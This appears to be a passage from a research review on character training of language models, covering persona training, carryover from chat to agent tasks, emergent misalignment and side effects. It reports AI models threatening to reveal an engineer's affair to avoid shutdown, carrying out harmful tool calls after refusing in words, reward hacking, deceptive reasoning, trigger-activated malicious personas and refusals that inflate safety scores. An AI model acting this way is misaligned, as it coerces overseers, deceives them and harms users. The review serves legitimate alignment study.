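Prosociality rose in all groups over those two years, by an average of about 0.44 standard deviations, probably because children tend to become more generous as they grow up. Without a control group, the mentored children's rise would have looked like a growing effect of mentoring. We can't rule out the same mistake in Kirby's three-month result.

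Kosse and colleagues argue that children become more prosocial by imitating generous people they are close to. The mentors scored more than a standard deviation higher on prosociality than the mothers in these families, and the programme had its largest effect on children whose mothers scored low. It did not change the children's patience or willingness to take risks, traits on which the mentors hardly differed from the mothers. This is good evidence for imitation, because a general benefit of adult attention would not obviously be limited to the trait on which mentors and mothers differed. A statistical breakdown attributes about 40 percent of the effect to having a more prosocial role model and 20 percent to spending more time in close interaction, but it assumes that nothing else the programme changed was linked to these two factors.

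The children's advantage lasted for two years after the mentors left, but this does not by itself show that changing someone's surroundings has lasting effects and meditation does not. The mentoring ended after a year, and the children went back to ordinary afternoons with their families. If unchanged surroundings weaken a trained disposition, the advantage should have faded. Either the children had made the mentor's example their own, or the programme had also changed something at home or at school that lasted after the mentor left.

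There is some evidence that the mentoring programme changed the children's surroundings. *Mentoring and Schooling Decisions* (Falk, Kosse and Pinger, 2025) reports that it affected parents as well as children. According to the University of Würzburg, mentored children were 11 percentage points more likely to enter the academic track of secondary school, and the difference was still there five years later. A different school brings different classmates and teachers, who could help to maintain a child's prosociality. But this follow-up measured schooling, so it doesn't show whether the children were still more generous. Kosse said in an interview with BOLD (*Exposure to a prosocial role model shows strong effects*) that the researchers plan to follow the participants into adulthood.

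The comparison with meditation is also uneven. The Chinese students spent about 14 hours on their compassion course, including homework, while the mentored children were younger and spent more than six times as long with their mentors. The effects of a compassion course might last just as long if it were given to eight-year-olds and took as many hours as the mentoring, and eight weeks of mentoring might have no lasting effect.

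Mentoring does not always have lasting social effects either. Another German experiment paired disadvantaged adolescents with university students as mentors. After one year, the mentoring had improved their mathematics grades, their career plans and a combined measure of patience and social skills. Three years after the start, the gains in grades and career plans remained, but the gain in patience and social skills did not. Kosse and colleagues regard primary school as a sensitive period for prosociality, which would fit the difference between the two programmes' results, though the programmes also had different aims and measures.

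## Does a character trained in chat carry over to agent tasks?

Developers train character mostly on conversations, but models increasingly work as agents, using tools over many steps to send emails, run code or manage files. A model that is kind in chat may have learned little more than how to hold a kind conversation. The evidence so far is mixed. In one test, much of a chat-trained character disappeared from the emails models wrote during agent tasks. Several models have also refused a harmful request in words while carrying it out with a tool. Yet Anthropic greatly reduced harmful choices in agent tests by training a model on advice chats, provided the advice was carefully reasoned.

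### A recipe for eleven characters

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open recipe for character training. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) to take on each of 11 personas. Some personas, such as the sarcastic, poetic and nonchalant ones, mainly affect how the model talks. Three involve values. The "loving" assistant cares for all living beings, the "flourishing" one puts the good of humanity first, and the "misaligned" one hides harm in advice that seems helpful.

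Each persona starts from a constitution of about ten handwritten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous assistant is that it teases people gently, as long as this stays respectful.

The model then learns from a teacher. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Training treats the teacher's answer as the preferred one in each pair, using a method called direct preference optimization. Its main term is

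loss = −log σ(β × (P − R))

where P is the change since the start of training in the log probability that the model gives to the preferred answer, R is the same change for the rejected answer, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant β, here 0.1, sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

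In the last stage, the model produced its own training material. It responded 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about itself, including a request for a long Wikipedia-style biography covering its beliefs and values. It also held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on all 12,000 texts, aiming to have it fill in details of the character that the short constitution leaves out.

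Every stage of this recipe uses chat. None of it involves a tool, a file or a task with several steps.

### Naming the character from the text

To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues trained a classifier, a small language model that reads an answer and names the persona it most likely came from. They scored it with F1, which combines two quantities. For a given persona, precision is the share of answers labelled with it that really came from it, and recall is the share of its answers that the classifier labels correctly. Then

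F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of 1 is perfect, and guessing among 11 personas gives about 0.09.

They used the classifier to test whether the character persists when instructions or earlier replies work against it. In one test, they added instructions such as a request to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. Models given the persona only in a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while the trained models mostly stayed in character. In another test, the original, untrained model gave the first answer, and the trained model continued the conversation after the user wrote "Tell me more". The classifier scored 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. Without training on the self-written material, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so that last stage helped.

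They also gave the models pairs of traits, told them to adopt one without naming it in their answer, and had a judge model identify which trait they had chosen. Before training, the three models' rankings of about 150 traits correlated at 0.44 on average. After training on the loving constitution, they correlated at 0.87, so the models had moved towards much the same character. But the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also been the teacher, and may favour the kind of loving answer it produces itself. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

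A larger limitation is that both tests measure manner. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, casual and poetic versions of Llama all decline to help, each in its own style. Maiya and colleagues present this as a feature of the method, which changes how the assistant says things more than what it says. Manner is most of what a sarcastic persona has to learn, but a loving persona should also treat people differently, and a classifier can recognise it by its gentle wording alone. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, writes that character is easy to imprint on a model and that the hard part is getting data that match the developer's intentions. He also says in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025) that the classifier method "needs more investment".

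### The same models write emails

In 2026 another researcher used the released models and classifier to repeat the test in an agent task. The model received a long prompt describing its tools and working context, then a task from a user. It called tools and received simulated results until it sent an email. The researcher applied the classifier only to the body of that email. The test covered ten of the personas and left out the misaligned one because its final version was not openly available.

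Emails are a fairly favorable test of carryover because free prose, unlike a line of code, leaves room for a poetic or affectionate character to show. The researcher also ran the models on ordinary chat prompts for comparison.

| Stage of training | F1 on chat answers | F1 on emails in agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before character training | not reported | about chance |
| After learning from the teacher | not reported | 0.18 to 0.26 |
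| After the full recipe | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.29 to 0.55 |

The drop is 30 points or more for all three models. The chat scores are probably close to the classifier's maximum, because it was trained on answers to prompts from the same collection. The researcher treated these scores as a replication of the original 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95, but those figures come from the harder "Tell me more" test, so the match is less exact than it looks. Still, some of the character clearly carried over to the emails. Each stage of training raised the score, and the full training brought it well above chance. The result varied widely between personas.

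This test changed two things at once, since the model was both writing an email and working as an agent. A reader pointed out that the email format alone might make models lose their character. The researcher therefore removed the agent material from the prompt and asked the models to draft the email instead of sending it. Most of the drop came from the agent setting, and a smaller part came from the email format.

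### Is the character missing, or does the classifier miss it?

The classifier was trained only on chat answers. An email has a greeting, a purpose and a sign-off, so a classifier that relies on typical chat phrases could fail on it even when a human reader would recognize the character immediately. This is the same measurement invariance problem discussed earlier for questionnaires. The classifier also has no option for "no particular character", so it must assign a plain business email to one of the 11 personas.

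In the follow-up, the classifier did better on the drafted emails, so unfamiliarity with emails in general cannot account for most of the drop. But emails from agent tasks may be shorter or more formulaic, and the classifier might do worse on such emails.

Researchers could settle this by testing the classifier on emails known to be in character. They could put the constitution in the model's prompt during the same agent tasks, tell it to write in character, and keep the emails in which people who haven't been told the persona can identify it. If the classifier also identifies the persona in those emails, its low score for the trained models reflects a weaker character. If it fails on them, the low score is weak evidence about the models. The same people could then read the trained models' emails to measure the loss directly. Retraining the classifier on agent emails would take less work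 but be less conclusive, because the classifier might learn to recognise a persona from traces too faint for any recipient to notice.

For most of the ten personas, even a confirmed loss of character in the emails may reflect good judgement as much as poor generalization, because an assistant writing to a customer on someone else's behalf has good reason to leave out sarcasm or rhymes. The test would reveal more about the loving persona if it measured what the model did, such as whether it warned the recipient about a problem that the task gave it no reason to mention.

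### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Other researchers have directly compared what models say with what they do when they receive harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and this training has traditionally relied on chat. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models and found cases in all of them where the model refused a request in its text but carried it out with a tool call. Even with safety instructions added to the prompt, 219 such cases remained across the six models.

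*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compared the same kinds of request in chat and with tools, using 2,304 prompts. A model's refusal rate in chat was a poor predictor of how safe its tool calls were. In the worst cases, models made unsafe tool calls for 66 percent of the requests they had refused in chat. The researchers also measured the internal signal that accompanies a refusal in five models. In four of them, the signal was weaker when the model was choosing an action, and a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. This suggests that the chat training had not fully reached the process that selects actions. But artificially restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe calls in four of the models, mostly by stopping the model from making any call. A weak refusal signal is therefore at most part of the cause.

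Refusing is a narrower disposition than compassion or honesty, and these experiments did not themselves train a character. But they are stronger evidence than the emails on the most important point, because a harmful tool call is an action and can be identified without using a classifier to interpret its style.

Anthropic found the same problem in its own models. In one test, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models, including the Claude 4 family, threatened to reveal the affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. They conclude that in situations this training didn't cover, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with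 this, the model behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The researchers also considered whether the safety training itself had rewarded such behaviour, or whether training for skills such as coding had caused it. They rejected both explanations, partly because models improved during further reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about what training for other skills might do.

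### Reasons and stories instead of examples

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to train on agent tasks that resemble the test. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant has a strong goal and declines an unethical way to reach it. They then measured how often the trained model chose the harmful action in three tests, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

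| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chats advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples without explanations helped surprisingly little, even though each showed the right choice in a situation much like the test. To produce the examples with explanations, the researchers gave the same model an added instruction to think about ethics and openness, then removed that instruction before training. Examples with explanations still worked better when they cut all the datasets to the same number of examples.

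The last row is the most direct evidence on whether training in chat carries over to agent tasks. In these chats, the user has a dilemma, such as a goal that would be easier to reach by breaking a rule, and the assistant only gives advice, with no tools and nothing of its own at stake. Yet training on them reduced harmful actions in the agent tests as much as training on a dataset 28 times larger that was built to resemble those tests. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on imitations of the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in very different situations more often than later models. The blackmail test alone would not have shown this, just as a compassion course can look effective if the test resembles its exercises.

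The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each answer and then rewrite it to fit its constitution more closely. When they left out the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent, hardly better than with no added training. So the topic and the chat format did not produce the improvement by themselves. The result does not fully separate the effect of better explanations from that of better advice, since rewriting probably improved both.

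In another approach, Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well, without demonstrations of the assistant's conduct. They then taught it to chat in the usual way. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, which is still high for blackmail. The stories did not involve blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations and narrated the character's thoughts as it set a boundary or stayed calm. The researchers aren't sure that this emphasis on psychological health matters, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

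Adding descriptions of tools to some of the training chats was a much simpler change, and it also made the models improve faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were of no use for the requests in those chats. Perhaps the presence of tools had become a cue that the chat lessons did not apply.

These results come from a developer's tests of its own models in a few staged scenarios, but related work is consistent with them. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme in which some models read texts explaining their intended values before training on examples of behaviour. These models followed the values better than models trained only on the examples, including in situations the training had not covered.

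Learning a character together with its reasons does not guarantee better conduct, though. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on different constitutions. The models adopted the constitutions' preferences, such as for certain cheeses or for American options, and two of them cited the motivation they had learned. In blackmail-style agent tests, the two models trained on rules took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the one trained on an underlying value did so about as often. A preference for certain cheeses gives a model no reason to avoid blackmail, so this is not strong evidence against Anthropic's method. The result suggests that the improvement at Anthropic came from what the training taught about ethics, and that a well-defined character alone would not have been enough.

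### A disposition with a correct amount

It is hard to say how much kindness a model should have, and so whether training has produced too much. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, chose a disposition with an exact target. They wanted models to be averse to risk with their own resources, on the theory that an AI with bad goals would then rather accept a modest payment for cooperating than gamble on seizing power. The target is a formula for how much the agent values gaining x dollars:

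u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

The agent picks the option with the highest average u. A guaranteed $40 has a u of −0.67 and a coin flip for $100 averages −0.68, so the agent takes the $40 even though the flip pays $50 on average. But it prefers a 75 percent chance of $600 (−0.25) to a guaranteed $5 (−0.95), so the right amount of caution still includes accepting good bets.

Dhoot and colleagues wrote 12 versions of a constitution describing such an agent. The model answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. Training moved the model's word probabilities towards those of a copy that had the constitution in its prompt.

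The test asked models to choose between gambles with stated probabilities, a format kept out of the training. In one example, an agent with $70,000 chooses between an 86 percent chance of gaining $28,000 and a 78 percent chance of gaining $890,000, and loses everything if the chosen gamble fails. The formula favours the smaller prize. At such stakes, its ranking depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything, so a model that simply picks the gamble less likely to fail will score as well as one that has learned the formula.

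In another version, the model had to commit to a choice by making a tool call. A further set, also with tool calls, offered favourable gambles that the agent should accept. The table gives percentages before and after training. The first three results are for the constitution that did best on the menus, and the last is an average over all 12 constitutions.

| Model | Right choice on menus | Right choice by tool call | Favourable gambles accepted | Immediate reward preferred |
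|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44 to 54 | 73 to 97 | 100 to 97 | 55 to 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19 to 39 | 57 to 100 | 100 to 98 | 33 to 72 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10 to 86 | 33 to 90 | 100 to 59 | 25 to 43 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14 to 91 | 36 to 100 | 100 to 0 | 7 to 26 |

The disposition appeared to carry over to tool calls in all four models. The two Qwen models are better evidence of this than the largest Gemma model, because they avoided the bad gambles and still took the good ones. The Gemma model made the right choice every time in the ordinary tool-call test, but it also turned down every favourable gamble. It had apparently learned to refuse all risk when it had to act, which would look the same on the ordinary test as the intended disposition. The Qwen models' much lower scores on the menus may be partly due to the instructions, which told the models to think briefly and return only a label.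 The tool-call tests had no such instruction. They also consisted of a single decision, which is very different from a long task where nobody points out that a choice is risky.

The amount of training mattered more than most details of the constitution. With the constitution that eventually worked best, Gemma-4-12B made the right choice on the menus 19 percent of the time after 2 million tokens, 20 percent after 4 million, and 83 percent after 8 million. Stopping at 4 million would have made the method look barely effective on this model. Qwen3.5-9B, however, did best after 1 or 2 million tokens and then declined slightly. The constitution's wording also had an effect, as all four models learned more from statements about what the agent is like than from procedures to follow in certain situations.

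Training also had an unintended effect on all four models, making them more likely in multiple-choice questions to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. This could follow from the trained risk aversion, because later rewards are usually less certain. But Dhoot and colleagues also trained each model on an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection, and that training raised the preference for immediate reward from 33 to 53 percent in Qwen3.8-27B and from 55 to 63 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. Part of the change in the Qwen models therefore seems to come from character training itself, whatever the character. Training on the unrelated character made little difference in the Gemma models, so the risk-averse constitution is the more likely cause there.

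## Does good behaviour trained on one subject spread to others?

Developers can't write training examples for every subject that users will bring up, so character training needs to produce good behaviour that spreads beyond the subjects it covers. Researchers first saw this kind of spread with bad behaviour. In 2026 OpenAI found that rewarding good behaviour in health conversations also made a model cheat less on programming tasks. This is good evidence that good behaviour can spread between subjects. There is less evidence that all good behaviour depends on one underlying trait, and training one good trait can weaken another.

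### How bad behaviour spreads

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on flawed code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. OpenAI found the same effect after fine-tuning a model on wrong advice about car maintenance, when its suggestions for making money included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

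OpenAI traced the effect to a "misaligned persona" in the model's internal activity, which fits Marks and colleagues' view that training selects a character. Other researchers attribute it to the intent that the data imply, or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues note that each explanation is based on different models and data, so nobody has tested them against one another.

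One experiment suggests that the effects of training on a consistent character spread further than the effects of training on mistakes. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open models on answers to everyday questions about health, careers and cars. They trained some versions on a malicious character's answers and others on answers that were wrong but not malicious. The malicious answers made the models much more misaligned on other prompts and hardly changed their scores on a general knowledge test. The wrong answers lowered the knowledge scores but caused almost no misalignment. This last result differs from OpenAI's with car advice, perhaps because Su and colleagues used smaller models or a stricter definition of misalignment. The malicious answers were also more extreme than the wrong ones, which could partly explain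 why they caused more misalignment.

Bad behaviour does not spread evenly, either. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often differed in which behaviours had become worse, so an average score can show that bad behaviour has spread without showing which kinds.

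### A small test of the reverse

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, asked whether narrow training in good behaviour would spread in the same way. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to be helpful but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers to one kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. The safe answers followed one of four constitutions, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or obedience to humans.

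All the narrowly trained models became safer in general, including on a kind of request that the researchers had removed from the training data, such as help with weapons after training on harassment. But the models may have learned a general habit of declining, since that is often the safe answer to a harmful request.

Del Pinal and colleagues also ranked the four constitutions by how safe the models became. The ranking changed when the models were trained on only one kind of harmful request instead of all kinds. So the constitution that works best on the kinds of request used in training may not be the one whose effects spread furthest.

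### Rewarding fifteen traits

In June 2026, OpenAI published a much larger test, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers chose fifteen beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and attention to risks. A language model then wrote realistic conversations that called for these traits in twelve areas, including health, law, engineering and creative writing. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. In one conversation, a user is writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a trial that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant retracts the claim and explains what the remaining evidence supports.

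These conversations made up 5 percent of the reinforcement learning data, and the model earned reward for meeting the criteria. The other 95 percent was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power, but trained only on the standard mixture. It serves as an active control group, because ordinary reinforcement learning also changes how a model behaves.

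The training worked in-domain, with the trained model scoring 0.607 on new conversations testing seven of the fifteen traits, compared with 0.406 for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the effect went further using 53 public and internal evaluations built independently of the training data. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the improvement was statistically significant on 30 after correcting for multiple comparisons. It did significantly worse on three. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points.

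Some of the improvement carried over to agent tasks, although the training did not directly reward good behaviour with tools. In a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 91 percent to a still high 68 percent. Gains were also smaller on the 16 evaluations that used data from real users. The trained model did better on 14 of those, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

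### Training on health alone

The model had not seen the 53 evaluations, but many of them tested behaviour close to the fifteen traits, in areas the training also covered. A model rewarded for honesty about engineering might do better on a programming test without having changed more broadly. Two further training runs removed much of this overlap by leaving out whole subjects.

| Subjects of the 5 percent | Tested on | Compared with the baseline |
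|---|---|---|
| Health only | 19 evaluations outside health | Better on 17 (14 significantly), significantly worse on 1, average gain 11.3 points |
| Everything except health and science | Health and mental health | Better, including on evaluations that use criteria written by doctors |

These runs are the best evidence in the study. The conversations added in the health-only run had nothing to do with programming, so they could not have taught the model rules about honest code. Yet the model's score for avoiding reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in a test to get a high score without doing the task) rose from 0.136 to 0.400 on impossible programming tasks, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. The effect also appeared in the other direction, in the run without health or science, so it doesn't depend on something special about medical conversations.

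However, in both runs the evaluations differed from the training more in subject than in trait. A tendency to admit what one doesn't know would help with both a missing medical trial and an impossible programming task. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that their training and evaluations may both involve such tendencies, and consider this part of their hypothesis. Honesty that carries over from medicine to programming is valuable to a developer, but the runs don't show that a model trained to be truthful also becomes fairer or kinder. Testing that would require training some traits and measuring others.

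Another limit is that the statistics account for variation between a model's answers but not between training runs, so the comparison is a little like giving thousands of questions to one trained person and one untrained person. All three versions of the training did improve on the baseline, which is reassuring.

### Had the model just become more cautious?

To check whether the conversations alone could explain the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial behaviour improved significantly on seven. The gains therefore depended on the reward, not just on exposure to difficult ethical situations.

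A more serious possibility is that the trained model scored higher because it refused more often. It refused 23.9 percent of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2 percent for the baseline. In everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. When the researchers looked only at prompts that neither model had refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

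But seven of those 20 evaluations measure the trained traits themselves. Without them, the average gain falls to about 0.06. When neither model refused, the two scored almost the same on the test for scheming (0.549 and 0.551), and the trained model did very slightly worse on the test for deception in written reasoning. Much of the improvement on these two tests may therefore have come from refusals. Refusing can be the right response to a request to deceive someone, but it is weaker evidence of honesty than completing the task honestly.

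The gain on impossible programming tasks is harder to dismiss, because the trained model refused slightly less often than the baseline and scored 0.218 higher when neither refused.

### One good trait or many?

If good behaviour came from a single trait, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should also do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 evaluations. The average correlation between the models' rankings on any two evaluations was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, the average nearly always fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the correlation is higher than chance would produce. But it is very weak, lower than the 0.20 that Hartshorne and May found for children's honesty in different situations.

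Part of this weak correlation comes from general ability, because a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false claims. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063. Even tests of apparently the same behaviour sometimes disagreed, as two tests of reward hacking did.

A large set of evaluations could still rank models fairly reliably. By the formula used earlier for tests of honesty, the total score on 33 evaluations with an average correlation of 0.107 would correlate at about 0.80 with the total on 33 similar ones. This estimate is rough because the actual correlations vary widely and come from only 13 models.

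Training can raise every score and still leave the correlations low, as with people, so the low correlation is consistent with the health-only result. That result doesn't prove there is a single trait, though, because the training could have strengthened several separate habits that are useful in many subjects.

### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

Most studies report only whether a behaviour spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked for a rule that predicts how much it spreads. They fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe answers about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often the models gave unsafe advice on those subjects and on others, such as cooking and home repairs. They did the same with sycophantic answers to legal and medical questions. They also varied the training settings so that some models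 learned the behaviour much more strongly than others.

For a given pair of subjects, the results lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The function Φ⁻¹, or probit, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It turns 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1 and 16 percent into about −1. The conversion stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where rates have little room left to change. The constant α sets how common the behaviour is on the other subject when it occurs half the time on the trained one. The slope β sets how quickly the rate on the other subject rises with the rate on the trained one.

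Suppose a model gives unsafe medical advice 84 percent of the time, and we want to predict how often it will give unsafe advice on home repairs. We use the slope of 0.63 that Mukherjee and colleagues measured for this pair of subjects in one of their set-ups, and assume that α is −0.5. The probit of 84 percent is about 1, so the right-hand side is −0.5 + 0.63 × 1 = 0.13, which converts back to a rate of about 55 percent. If the training had been weaker and the model gave unsafe medical advice only half the time, the predicted rate for home repairs would be about 31 percent.

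When the researchers pooled all five models, the line explained at least 90 percent of the variation (R² of 0.9 or more) in each of the 14 comparisons in their main analysis. A harder test is to fit the line to four models and predict the fifth. Here, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the fifth model's average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice had an R² below zero.

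The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both behaviours. That is small enough for a developer to tell whether a behaviour will spread a little or a lot, but too large to help much with rare failures, where the important difference may be between one answer in a hundred and one in ten thousand.

### Which layers to train

Changing the learning rate, the length of training or similar settings mostly didn't alter the relationship between how much of the behaviour a model learned and how far it spread. Gentler training reduced the spread, but only because the model learned less of the behaviour. Choosing which part of the model to train could change the relationship.

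A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models had between 28 and 64. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three layers at a time. For unsafe advice, training the last three layers gave a shallower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. From medicine to home repairs, for example, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The table shows the effect this difference would have if α were −0.5 in both cases.

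| Unsafe medical advice | Predicted unsafe advice on home repairs, first three layers | Same, last three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 13% | 19% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 84% | 55% | 45% |
| 98% | 79% | 60% |

A shallower slope limits the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well, and the measured rates roughly fit this pattern. The researchers compared pairs of models that had learned the unsafe behaviour about equally strongly. When both models gave unsafe answers at least half the time on the trained subject, the one whose last layers were trained typically had a rate 28 points lower on new subjects. When both rates on the trained subject were low, the rates on new subjects often barely differed. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference however strongly the models had learned it, and they were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the trained one.

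A developer who wants good behaviour to spread would presumably want a steep slope. But Mukherjee and colleagues tested only unsafe and sycophantic personas, so nobody yet knows whether the same rule holds for prosocial personas. It might not, because an assistant that already behaves well most of the time has little room to improve.

All the subjects were also kinds of advice, which are much more alike than medical conversations and programming. And much of what spread was probably carelessness rather than malice. The main judge rated 25.4 percent of one large set of answers unsafe, while a judge using the criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment flagged only 4.3 percent of them. The results still lay close to a line under the stricter criteria.

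### Traits that stay in their context

Sometimes a trained behaviour hardly spreads because the model has learned to show it only in a certain context. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this with system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They propose that a model has a default persona, which it shows when it gets no special instructions and which also influences its behaviour under other instructions. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour everywhere. If the system prompt used in training calls up a very different persona, the new behaviour should mostly be limited to that persona.

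They trained 120 models, covering four behaviours, 15 system prompts and two base models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning more briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each model, they measured narrowness:

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

Before training, they also measured how far each system prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The learned behaviour tended to be narrower when the prompt moved this activity further, with an average correlation of 0.72 in one base model and 0.59 in the other.

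A correlation could have other causes, so Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance directly. In one case, they first taught a model with a "playful mentor" prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would without the prompt. When they then trained it to reward hack under that prompt, it cheated about as often under other prompts, so the narrowness was about zero, compared with 18.5 points without the first step. This supports their explanation much better than the correlation alone.

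If the theory also holds for good behaviour, a caring character trained under an instruction such as "you are a counsellor" might appear mainly when the model gets that instruction, and training without such an instruction should make the character spread further. But none of the four behaviours Zhao and colleagues studied was prosocial, and the only context they considered was the system prompt. They leave open whether the theory applies to contexts that develop over a conversation, and they did not study the change from chatting to using tools.

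Other cues can also limit when a trait appears. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious answers to prompts that began with a trigger, such as a rare word, and 500 good answers to the same prompts without it. The models showed the malicious character strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent. A good trait could accidentally become tied to a feature that all its training examples shared, and an evaluation with the same feature would not reveal the problem.

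### Side effects on other traits

Training a character can also change traits the developer did not mean to change. For example, the risk-averse models described earlier became less willing to wait for a larger reward. *Side Effects of Character Training* looked for such changes systematically. It used one base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and the same eleven characters as Open Character Training, and scored each trained version on all eleven constitutions.

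The scores come from EigenBench. Several models answer the same moral dilemmas, and models from the group judge which of two answers better fits a given constitution. The method gives more weight to judges that score well and expresses the results as Elo ratings, as in chess. *EigenBench* (2025), which introduced the method, had already tried it on a Llama model trained to be loving and reported that the training had worked.

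On average, training raised a model's rating on its own constitution by 156 points, which means its underlying score became about two and a half times as large. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy but only 15 for "goodness". The base model had already learned to be helpful, harmless and honest, so it probably had little room to improve on goodness.

Training on any of the other ten characters, including the loving one, lowered the model's goodness rating. Training on goodness also made the model less loving. So these two traits don't strengthen each other, at least as these constitutions define them, even though they sound closely related. More worryingly, training on the sarcastic character raised the model's rating on the misaligned constitution by 140 points, more than training on the misaligned constitution itself did (115). Instructing the base model to be sarcastic did not have this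 effect.

These results come from one small model, and the judges were language models. A judge may score a harsh tone as bad values, and a misaligned model may be an unreliable judge. OpenAI found fewer side effects, with significant declines on only three of its 53 evaluations, possibly because its training rewarded fifteen traits together. A model that became more truthful but less fair would have lost reward. Someone who trains only one trait doesn't have this protection unless they also measure the others.

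## Do a model's statements about its values predict its choices?

A language model's statements about its values are mostly a poor guide to what it does in a separate task, although they are easy to collect and fairly consistent in fully trained assistants. Answers about a specific behaviour predict choices better than answers about general traits, but only for some behaviours. Testing choices directly is also difficult, because it is unclear what a model gives up by being kind or honest, and because models can often recognise a test.

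### Questionnaires and behaviour

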